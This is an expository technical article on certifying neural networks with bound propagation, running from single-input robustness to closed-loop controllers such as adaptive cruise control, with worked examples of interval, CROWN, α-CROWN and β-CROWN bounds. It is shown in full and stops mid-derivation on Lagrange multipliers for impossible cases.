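# Certifying neural networks with bound propagation, from single inputs to behaviour over time

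## Certificates, policies and properties over time

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving statements about trained neural networks. Unlike testing, which checks a network's outputs on a sample of inputs, verification covers every input in a stated set, usually an infinite one. A successful proof is a certificate, which guarantees that a stated property holds for every input, or every starting state, in that set.

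Bound propagation is a common way to get a certificate. The verifier starts from the limits on the input, computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on what the first layer can produce, uses those to limit the second layer, and continues to the output. If every value between the final limits is acceptable, no input in the set can cause the failure. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, the tool that came first in the competition, builds on this technique.

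Much of this work concerns networks that make a single prediction, such as image classifiers. A network that drives a car may produce ten outputs a second, and each output affects the inputs that follow, so it is much harder to prove a property of the whole drive than of one output.

### Robustness at a single input

A feedforward ReLU network is a chain of simple steps. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. With two hidden layers the whole network is

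f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

A classifier of this kind outputs a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input very close to a correctly classified input x₀ that is classified differently. Closeness is usually defined by a perturbation set, which contains all points x whose distance from x₀ is at most some small number ε. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, lists three common ways to measure this distance. The most common in practice lets each coordinate, such as a pixel, change independently by up to ε, so in two dimensions the perturbation set is a square.

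If i is the right class, robustness at x₀ is the statement

fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and every class j ≠ i.

The verifier can check this by minimising each difference over the perturbation set and confirming that the smallest value is positive. Ten classes give nine such minimisation problems. The method does not depend on the inputs being images or the outputs being classes. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, define a specification as any condition on the input paired with any condition on the output, and robustness is one instance.

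### Verified, falsified, unknown

A very small network can illustrate all three verdicts a verifier can return. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output y = c − h₁ − h₂, where c is a fixed bias. The property to verify is y > 0. Since h₁ + h₂ = |x|, the true minimum of y is c − 1. A crude verifier that bounds each neuron separately only places each between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on y is c − 2.

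| Bias c | Computed lower bound | True minimum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | verified |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | unknown |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 | falsified, once someone tries x = 1 |

With c = 1.5 the property is true, but the verifier cannot prove it. The worst case it computes has h₁ = h₂ = 1, which would need x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The computed range is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce, plus some that it cannot. If the whole range is safe, the real outputs are safe too, but if part of it is unsafe, that part may contain only outputs that no input produces, and the alarm is then false. The bound is negative for both c = 1.5 and c = 0.8, so it cannot by itself distinguish a false alarm from a real one. To show that an alarm is real, someone has to find an input and run the network on it to confirm that the output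 is unsafe.

There is one exception. Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, label an enclosure "true" if it lies wholly inside the good set, "false" if it lies wholly outside, and "undetermined" if it partly overlaps. With c = −0.5, the computed range of y is −2.5 to −0.5, so every input fails.

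A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. The crude verifier above is sound but incomplete. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, which are ReLU neurons whose input can be positive or negative over the perturbation set. Both h₁ and h₂ are unstable, but splitting the problem at x = 0 removes the difficulty. For x ≥ 0 the second neuron always outputs zero, so y ≥ 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the other half works the same way. This method, called branch and bound, splits a problem into cases and bounds each one until every case is proved or a counterexample is found. In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, the first bound, −2.1, is a false alarm, and two rounds of splitting then find a real counterexample. For ReLU networks branch and bound is complete in principle, but the underlying problem is NP-complete and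 the number of cases can grow very large. Linear relaxation takes less computation. It replaces a nonlinear function such as ReLU with a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound.

The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner and colleagues). When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it to check. Earlier editions accepted inputs that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample slightly outside the input set, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the constraints exactly.

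### A policy in a loop

A policy is a function, here a neural network, that chooses an action from what it observes. The plant is the system that the policy acts on, described by equations for its next state. Together they form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next observation. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as

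uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁), xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ),

where N is the network, P the plant, x the state and u the action.

Adaptive cruise control is a standard test case. In the version that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, set out, a car follows another car, and the car in front suddenly brakes. The network receives its own car's speed, the gap, the relative speed and two fixed settings, and every 0.1 s it outputs an acceleration command. For each car the plant equations are

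position′ = speed, speed′ = acceleration,
acceleration′ = −2 · acceleration + 2 · command − 0.0001 · speed²,

where the prime means rate of change and the last term is air drag. The front car starts somewhere between 90 and 110 metres along the road at a speed of 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The following car starts between 10 and 11 at a speed of 30 to 30.2. Neither is accelerating at the start, and the front car's command is then −2. For the next 5 seconds the gap must stay at or above 10 + 1.4 · v, where v is the following car's speed. The number of steps that a property covers is its horizon, written T, and here T = 50.

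The smallest starting gap is 90 − 11 = 79 metres, and the largest required distance at the start is 10 + 1.4 · 30.2 = 52.28 metres, which leaves almost 27 metres to spare. A car that held its speed at 30 would lose about 11 metres of gap over the 5 seconds and would still keep the required distance. The proof has to rule out that the network does something worse, such as speeding up, from some starting state in those ranges.

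Bad decisions also take time to have an effect. Suppose the equations advance in steps of 0.1 s, and each quantity changes by 0.1 times its current rate of change. The first command then alters the car's acceleration at step 1, its speed (and with it the required distance) at step 2, and its position only at step 3. Checking each command by itself would miss these delayed effects, so verifiers track the state over time.

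The reachable set at step k contains every state that the closed loop can be in after k steps. At the start it is the box of ranges above, with gaps from 79 to 100. One step later the gaps run from 79.18 to 100.22. From then on the set depends on the network, and its exact shape soon becomes too complicated to compute, so verifiers compute a larger set that contains it. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the task as finding a set R̃ that contains all states reachable up to the time limit and no bad states. Because cars keep moving between decisions, this larger set must also contain the states they pass through between decisions.

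One way to bound a closed loop over T steps is to unroll it into one large computation graph and bound that. Another is to enclose the reachable set in a fixed shape such as a box, compute the next step from the box, and repeat. Each box includes some states that the loop can never be in, and the next step is computed from those states too, so the bounds grow. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, regards the compounding as a fundamental challenge of such loops, because looseness in the network's output becomes looseness in its next input.

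The three verdicts carry over, but "falsified" is harder to establish. A counterexample is now a starting state whose run enters the bad set, and an ordinary simulation cannot prove that a run does so because it solves the plant equations only approximately. CORA, one of the tools in the report by Sasaki and colleagues, therefore simulates random runs first and, if one violates the property, recomputes that run with guaranteed enclosures. An enclosure of a single run is usually thin enough to lie entirely in the bad set, which proves the violation. Searching for bad runs without attempting a proof is called falsification. It is easier and needs fewer assumptions, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, but failing to find a bad run does not prove that none exists.

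### Always, eventually and until

"The gap must stay safe for 5 seconds" is a temporal property, a statement about a whole sequence of states. Engineers write such statements in temporal logic, which adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The variant most useful for physical systems is signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced. Its basic statements compare a number with a threshold, and its operators carry time windows. Judged at time t:

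- Always, □[a,b] φ: φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- Eventually, ◇[a,b] φ: φ holds at one or more moments from t + a to t + b.
- Until, φ U[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some moment t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ holds from t up to t′.

"Until" is the basic operator. "Eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never happens. Definitions of "φ until ψ" differ slightly on whether φ must still hold at the moment t′ when ψ holds. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, do not require this, whereas Besset and colleagues do. Under the stricter definition, "the car moves until it stands still" can never be true, so it is worth checking which definition a tool uses.

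The satisfaction margin measures how much a sequence satisfies or violates a formula. It is positive when the sequence satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. Researchers often call it "robustness", which can be confused with robustness to perturbations. For the cruise controller, the margin is the smallest value of gap − (10 + 1.4 · v) over the 5 seconds.

### Kinds of property, from easier to harder

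The most modest thing to ask of a policy π is that it choose the same action when its observation s is slightly wrong:

π(s + δ) = π(s) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For policies that pick from a finite list of actions, *CROP* (2021) certifies that perturbing the observation does not change the action, which is single-input robustness with actions in place of classes. If the action stays the same, so do the reward and the transition at that step, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) points out. A continuous action, such as an acceleration command, will nearly always shift a little, so the certificate bounds the size of the change instead. Both kinds of certificate cover only one observation. Guarantees about the total reward of a run are harder to get, and work on them continues. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement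 Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) gives lower bounds on the expected utility of that total reward.

Safety over a horizon asks that the loop avoid a bad set E from every starting state in a set X₀:

xₖ ∉ E for every x₀ ∈ X₀ and every k = 0, 1, …, T.

The cruise controller's property has this form, where E contains the states in which the gap is too small. The enclosures can be quite loose here, as long as they don't overlap E.

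Adding a goal set G takes that slack away:

xₖ ∉ E for every k = 0, 1, …, T, and x_T ∈ G, for every x₀ ∈ X₀.

One of Sasaki and colleagues' examples is a robot that starts near the point (3, 3) and must be within 0.5 of the origin in both coordinates after 6 seconds, which is 30 decisions. A square obstacle sits on the straight line between the two. Proving avoidance requires the enclosure to miss the obstacle, and proving arrival requires the entire final enclosure to fit inside the goal, so a bound that has grown too wide fails even if every real run ends at the origin. Arrival is harder to prove if the robot can arrive at any time within the window (E̅ U[0,T] G, with E̅ for "not in E"), because different starting states can arrive at different moments and the whole enclosure may never be inside the goal at once.

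Operators can also sit inside one another. Maler and Ničković give an example from circuit design: whenever a trigger rises, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. A cruise-control version, with "safe" for a sufficient gap, might be

□[0,2] (not safe → ◇[0,1] □[0,2] safe).

If the gap is too small at any time in the first 2 seconds, it must become safe within 1 second and stay safe for 2 seconds after that. The formula therefore covers 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 seconds, which is still only 50 decisions. Its logic makes it difficult, because whether the recovery clause applies, and when the recovery begins, can differ between starting states, and an enclosure groups all of those states together.

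Finally, a property may have no time limit:

xₖ ∉ E for every x₀ ∈ X₀ and every k ≥ 0.

Computing a finite number of reachable sets does not by itself settle whether the property holds for ever, and Schilling and Zimmermann prove that the general problem is undecidable even for trivial plants. Proofs for particular systems are still possible, typically using an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If an invariant contains X₀ and does not intersect E, the property holds for ever. Checking that a proposed set is invariant requires considering only one step of the loop from each state in the set.

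## Bounding the output of one network

The crude verifier in the earlier example used interval bound propagation, the simplest method of the family. The other methods carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, which takes more computation and usually gives tighter bounds. A network with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Both inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, and the output is

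y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Raising x₁ never lowers y, so y reaches its maximum at x₁ = 1, where the two terms are 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂. These add up to 2, so the true maximum is 2. The minimum is 0. Suppose we want to prove that y < 3.5.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For a linear layer it is easier to work with the centre of the range, μ = (l + u)/2, and its radius, r = (u − l)/2. A layer with weights W and biases b changes them as follows:

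new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W| r,

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because each input can move in either direction, and in the worst case all of them move the neuron the same way. ReLU never decreases, so its output range comes from applying it to both ends: [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use the same rule for any activation function that only rises, such as tanh, and put the cost of the whole calculation at about two runs of the network.

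In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The input to each hidden neuron then has centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies between −2 and 2, and the neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. Adding the two outputs gives centre 2 and radius 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. The lower limit is exact, but the upper limit is twice the true maximum and too high to prove y < 3.5.

Everything up to the final addition was exact. The first neuron outputs 2 at x = (1, 1), and the second outputs 2 at x = (1, −1). But a plain range contains no information about which input produces its extremes, so the sum again combines values that cannot occur together. This can happen at every layer, so the error tends to grow with depth.

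Interval bounds are often useless on networks that were not trained with verification in mind. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tried to certify a Transformer that classified sentences as positive or negative with 82% accuracy. They allowed one word in each sentence to change to a synonym. Intervals certified 0.6% of the test sentences, and the best linear bounds certified 65%. But on an LSTM, an older type of language network, none of the methods, including linear bounds, certified even 1%.

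### Two lines around each ReLU

Linear methods bound each neuron by a formula in the inputs, so that the connection between neurons survives. Linear layers pose no problem, since a linear formula of linear formulas is again linear. Nor do stable neurons: if l ≥ 0 the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero. For an unstable neuron with input z, where l < 0 < u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

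αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and is the lowest straight line that never falls below the graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1.

To get an upper bound on a weighted sum of neurons, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. For a lower bound it does the opposite. In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1 for both neurons. Both have weight 1, which gives

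y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which was not possible with intervals, and the bound now proves that y < 3.5. It can't prove that y < 2.5, although that is also true.

The remaining error comes from the lines themselves. At z = 0, the upper line is 1 while the ReLU is 0. At the input (1, 1), the first neuron's line is exact and the second's is too high by 1. At (1, 0), both are too high by 1/2. The total error is 1 everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1, so no point on that edge lowers the bound.

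### Substituting back to the input

With more layers, the verifier works backwards from the output. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each unstable ReLU there with the appropriate line, and rewrites the result in terms of the layer before. It repeats these steps until the expression contains only the inputs.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced a method of this kind, DeepPoly, on a network that happens to start with the same two neurons. If h₁ and h₂ are their outputs, the next layer computes s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂, and the two final outputs are

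o₁ = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d) + 1 and o₂ = ReLU(d).

Here s is the old y, which is never negative, so ReLU(s) = s. The range of d is −2 to 2, so ReLU(d) ≤ d/2 + 1. Substituting backwards,

o₁ ≤ s + d/2 + 2
= 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2
≤ 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.25(x₁ − x₂) + 4
= x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 ≤ 5.5.

Intervals give o₁ ≤ 7, and the true maximum is 5.

The last step needs no solver. A linear function over a box takes its extreme values at corners, and the right corner follows from the signs of the coefficients. If the lower bound is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b and the box has centre x₀ and radius ε, the minimum is

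a · x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

For perturbation sets defined with a different measure of distance, only the sum of absolute values changes. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula as part of its method, CROWN.

Whether a proof succeeds can also depend on when the property enters the calculation. In Singh and colleagues' example, the goal is to prove that o₁ is always greater than o₂. The computed ranges, 1 to 5.5 for o₁ and 0 to 2 for o₂, overlap, so they don't prove the property. Subtracting the outputs before computing bounds cancels the two copies of ReLU(d) and leaves o₁ − o₂ = ReLU(s) + 1, which is at least 1. Verifiers therefore treat the property as one more linear layer at the end of the network. Gowal and colleagues do this for intervals too, by merging the property with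 the last layer.

All of this assumes that l and u are already available for every unstable neuron. The verifier can compute them by treating each hidden neuron as the output and substituting back from there, one layer after another. Most of the computation in CROWN and DeepPoly goes into these extra passes.

### The slope of the lower line

The choice of α did not affect the upper bound on y, but it does affect the lower one. If both neurons use the same α,

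y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

The published methods differ in the slope they give the lower line. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. It makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l). CROWN and DeepPoly use slope 1 if u is larger than |l| and slope 0 if it is smaller, because that choice leaves the smaller area between the lines. In the example u and |l| are both 2, so the two slopes leave equal areas, and CROWN and DeepPoly choose differently.

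| Method | Lower slope α | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | none | 0 to 4 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.5 | −1 to 3 |
| CROWN | 1 | −2 to 3 |
| DeepPoly | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| True range | | 0 to 2 |

So a linear bound can be looser than an interval, and it makes sense to compute both and keep the tighter limit on each side. The tie makes CROWN look worse here than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on image classifiers with four and seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the largest perturbation CROWN could certify was 19 to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

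No fixed rule can be right everywhere, because the best slope depends on the rest of the network and on the property. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treat every α as a number to optimise, an approach now known as α-CROWN. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that comes out of the backward pass, the problem is to find

max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)).

The inner minimum has the closed form above. For the outer maximum, the verifier computes the gradient of the bound with respect to each α, takes a small step uphill, moves any α outside the interval from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end, and repeats. In the example, the bound is −2α, so its gradient is −2. Starting from CROWN's α = 1 with a step size of 0.25, α goes to 0.5 and then to 0, and the bound improves from −2 to −1 to 0. Every slope along the way gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop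 at any point, and a poor optimiser can only make the bound looser.

The older way to get tight bounds was linear programming. A linear program can use both lower lines, 0 and z, at once, and it finds the best bound that they and the upper line allow. With the same ranges l and u for the hidden neurons, the best choice of α gives the same bound. Xu and Zhang's group point out that α-CROWN can get tighter bounds than this, because the slopes in early layers also affect the ranges of later neurons, which a linear program takes as fixed.

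DeepPoly's example network shows how this happens. With α = 1 in the first layer, the computed range of s is −2 to 3 instead of 0 to 3, and that of d is −3 to 3 instead of −2 to 2. Now s looks unstable, the upper lines sit higher, and the bound on o₁ rises from 5.5 to 6. A linear program that starts from these wider ranges also gives 6, while optimising the first-layer slopes brings the bound back to 5.5. (Here, taking the interval ranges for s and d where they are tighter would repair it as well.)

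Optimising α can also tighten an upper bound, but only where a neuron enters with a negative coefficient, as LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. For example, h₂ has a negative coefficient in d = h₁ − h₂. The upper bound on d is 3 with α = 1, but it falls to 2, the exact maximum, with any α up to 0.5. Both coefficients in y are positive, so its upper bound is 3 for every α. Lowering that bound requires branch and bound or a relaxation that considers several neurons together.

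### Forward, backward and mixed passes

A forward pass can also compute linear upper and lower bounds for each neuron in terms of the inputs, using each layer's bounds to compute the next. This avoids a separate backward pass for every hidden neuron, but it misses some cancellations because it must replace each ReLU with a line before taking the later weights into account.

Xu and Shi's group work through a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, using lower slopes of 0. The network is so small that its true range is easy to find by checking where the ReLUs switch on and off.

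| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |
| Forward linear bounds | −56 | 24.29 |
| Backward linear bounds | −42 | 24.28 |
| True range (rounded) | −33 | 18.86 |

The forward and backward passes give practically the same upper bound. For the lower bound, the forward pass is no tighter than interval propagation, while the backward pass removes more than half of the error.

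A compromise that takes less computation is to compute the hidden neurons' ranges with intervals and then run a single backward pass from the output. For o₁ in DeepPoly's example, the backward pass still gives 5.5, because intervals are enough to establish that s is never negative and that d lies between −2 and 2. In a deeper network, the interval ranges widen, more neurons appear unstable, and the final pass uses looser lines. Forward linear bounds can supply the hidden ranges instead. For the Transformer above, this combination certified 65% of the sentences, compared with 60.6% for the forward pass alone.

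### Putting the plant in the same graph

Back-substitution does not require the function to be a neural network. Early implementations handled particular architectures, with a separate derivation for each. Xu and colleagues, in their paper on perturbation analysis, generalised them to any computation graph, meaning any function built from elementary operations in which no operation feeds back into itself. They named the general method LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis) and their software library auto_LiRPA.

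The algorithm resembles the backpropagation that computes gradients during training. Each operation has a rule that turns linear bounds in terms of its output into linear bounds in terms of its inputs. The algorithm starts from the network's output and visits an operation only after visiting every operation that uses its result. If several paths lead to the same operation, the algorithm adds their coefficients before applying that operation's rule. In the two-neuron example, this addition cancels the x₂ terms.

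An operation can enter the graph as soon as someone has found a line or plane above it and another below it. CROWN already covered S-shaped activations such as tanh, using a chord between two points of the curve where it bends one way and a tangent where it bends the other. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, do the same for the sine function, and for a product of two variables they use planes. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, for instance,

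x₁x₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁x₂ ≥ −x₁ − x₂ − 1,

and any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower bound. With products, squares, sines and division available, the equations of a car or a robot arm can go into the same graph as the policy that controls it. The 0.0001 · speed² of air drag in the cruise-control example, for instance, is simply one more operation.

Keeping the two together gives much tighter bounds than treating the network as a separate component. Suppose x₁ is part of the state, y is the output of a small policy, and the plant's equation is

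next x₁ = x₁ − 0.5y.

If we use intervals throughout, x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 4, so the next x₁ lies between −3 and 1. Using the tighter range for y, 0 to 3, narrows this only to between −2.5 and 1, because we still evaluate the plant's equation as if x₁ and y were unrelated, although y depends on x₁.

In a single graph, y ≤ x₁ + 2 gives

next x₁ ≥ x₁ − 0.5(x₁ + 2) = 0.5x₁ − 1 ≥ −1.5.

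For the upper bound, the lower line with α = 1 is y ≥ 2x₁, so the next x₁ is at most x₁ − x₁ = 0. The computed range is now −1.5 to 0, and the true range is −1 to 0. The slope of 1 gave the worst lower bound on y alone, but it is the best choice once the plant is included. This is a good reason to optimise α over the whole closed-loop expression rather than over the network alone.

### Cost, memory and choice of method

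For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues put the running time of CROWN at O(m²n³). One factor of m comes from the length of each backward pass, and the other from starting a new set of passes at every layer. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the work by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Interval propagation needs a fixed number of matrix–vector products per layer, so its work doubles with twice the depth and quadruples with twice the width.

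The comparison below gives the compute each method needs as a multiple of one ordinary run of the network, ignoring constant factors. The first four figures follow Xu and Shi's analysis.

| Method | Approximate cost | Sensible when |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | the network is very large, or its training used interval bounds |
| Intervals, then one backward pass | number of outputs | there are few outputs and the calculation has to run many times |
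| Forward linear bounds | number of inputs | there are few inputs and many neurons to bound |
| Backward passes for all layers (CROWN, DeepPoly) | number of neurons | the network is of moderate size and had ordinary training |
| α-CROWN | number of neurons × gradient steps | the bound from CROWN narrowly fails to prove the property |

For a controller with five inputs, one output and four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, forward bounds about five runs, and full CROWN up to 4,000. The difference in running time is smaller, because a graphics card can process a whole layer's backward passes at once, and passes that start in early layers are short. Even on a single processor core, CROWN took between 49 and 72 seconds in 2018 for an image classifier with six layers of 2,048 neurons.

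Memory is often a tighter limit than time. Intervals need two numbers per neuron, whereas a backward pass from a layer of n neurons to another layer of the same size needs a table of n² coefficients. For n = 1,000, that is a million numbers instead of 2,000. For n = 50,000, which is not unusual in an image network, it is 2.5 billion, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. A backward pass that starts from only a few outputs avoids this problem. When Xu and Shi's group used these bounds during training, one image classifier with ten classes used 4.7 gigabytes of memory for ordinary training, 11.3 with intervals, and 43.7 with intervals followed by a backward pass for all ten classes. Bounding the single number that training minimises, instead of the ten outputs, reduced the last figure to 18.6.

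Bound propagation is much faster than the alternatives. On small networks, Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with Reluplex, a solver that finds the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Fast-Lin certified a third to a half of that distance and ran more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, its results were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming, and it ran between 33 and 14,000 times faster. Some looseness is unavoidable for any fast method. The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of roughly ln n of the true distance on every ReLU network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The proof applies when distance is measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs.

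As of 2026, auto_LiRPA is still the most widely used implementation. It supplies the bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two verifiers in the two competitions up to 2025. Other current verifiers, including Marabou, CORA, NNV and PyRAT, also rely on some form of bound propagation.

Luna, which LeCates and Wu released in 2026, implements intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN in C++, which verifiers such as Marabou also use. It runs full CROWN at every gradient step and keeps the tightest range found so far for each hidden neuron. LeCates and Wu compared it with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of networks from the 2025 competition, with 20 gradient steps each. On ordinary processors, Luna's average bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and very slightly looser on two. It finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems within five minutes, while auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On graphics cards, both finished all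 the problems, and Luna was usually two to three times faster.

For a policy in a loop, the choice between Luna and auto_LiRPA depends on the plant. Luna handles the usual layers of image networks and controllers, as well as addition and subtraction, but it does not yet support sines or products of two variables. Its graph can therefore include a linear plant, but a car with air drag or a swinging pendulum still requires auto_LiRPA.

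## Tightening the bounds and the cost of doing so

Linear bounds prove that the two-neuron network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

never outputs more than 3, whatever the lower slopes, while the true maximum is 2. To prove y < 2.5, the verifier can split the problem into cases in which a neuron is no longer unstable.

Suppose it splits on the first neuron. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, that neuron outputs zero, and y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 2. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, the neuron passes its input through, but the second neuron is still unstable and needs its upper line:

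y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

This half is no better than before, so the verifier splits it again, on the second neuron. Three cases now cover every input:

- x₁ + x₂ < 0: y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2.
- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0: y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ < 0: y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The bound is now exact, but it took five bound computations instead of one. The first covered the whole problem, and each of the two splits added two more.

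### Splitting neurons and splitting inputs

Branch and bound does this automatically. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, takes one and bounds it. If the bound proves the property, the verifier closes the case. If not, it can run the network on the input where the bound is worst to check whether that input is a real counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the case in two and puts both parts back on the list. The cases are independent, so a graphics card can bound many of them at once. The worst bound over all current cases is valid for the whole problem, so a verifier that runs out of time still has a better bound than it started with.

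The other option is to split the inputs by cutting the box into smaller boxes. In the example, four squares of side 1 reduce the bound from 3 to 2.5, and sixteen squares of side 0.5 reduce it to 2.25. With squares of side d, the bound is 2 + d/2, which approaches 2 but never reaches it because the second neuron switches on along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and this diagonal passes through the square in the corner at (1, 1), however small that square is. Splitting the neuron avoids this by cutting along the diagonal.

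Splitting the input box narrows the ranges of all neurons at once, and each piece is again a box, which bound propagation handles without changes. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs split. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, while halving each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷². The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. CORA splits both at once. Controllers usually have few inputs, so input splitting is often practical for them. In a closed loop, a verifier can also split the reachable set between time steps.

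### Carrying the split conditions

Neuron splits have a complication that the example has so far avoided. Consider again the plant from the previous section, whose next state is x₁ − 0.5y, with a true range of −1 to 0. Suppose we want to prove that the next state is below 0.5. In the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ < 0, we have y = x₁ + x₂, so

next x₁ = x₁ − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) = 0.5(x₁ − x₂).

This case requires x₁ − x₂ to be negative, so the next state is negative too. But ordinary back-substitution ends by maximising over the whole input box, including points that belong to other cases. It finds a maximum of 1 at (1, −1) and fails to prove the property. No unstable neuron is left to split, so the verifier cannot continue by splitting. The bound is also looser than the bound of 0 obtained with α = 1 before any splitting.

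A linear programming solver can include the conditions, but it is slow on large networks and doesn't run well on graphics cards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include them in bound propagation with Lagrange multipliers. A Lagrange multiplier is a number β ≥ 0 that puts a price on violating a condition. Wherever x₁ − x₂ is negative, −β(x₁ − x₂) is zero or more, so adding it can only raise an upper bound:

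0.5(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂) = (0.5 − β)(x₁ − x₂).

The verifier can now maximise the right-hand side over the whole box, which gives 2 · |0.5 − β|. With β = 0 this is the old bound of 1, with β = 0.25 it is 0.5, and with β = 0.5 it is 0, which is exact.

In a deep network, every split neuron has its own β. When the backward pass reaches a layer with split neurons, it adds each β to that neuron's coefficient or subtracts it, depending on which side of the split the case covers, and then continues towards the input. This takes little extra computation. The verifier optimises the β values and the slopes α in the same gradient steps. Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound.

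Multipliers also expose impossible cases. Suppose two neurons have inputs x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5, and a case requires both to be positive. No x satisfies this. If both conditions have the same multiplier β, a lower bound on any output g becomes

g − β(x − 0.5) − β(−x − 0.5) = g + β.

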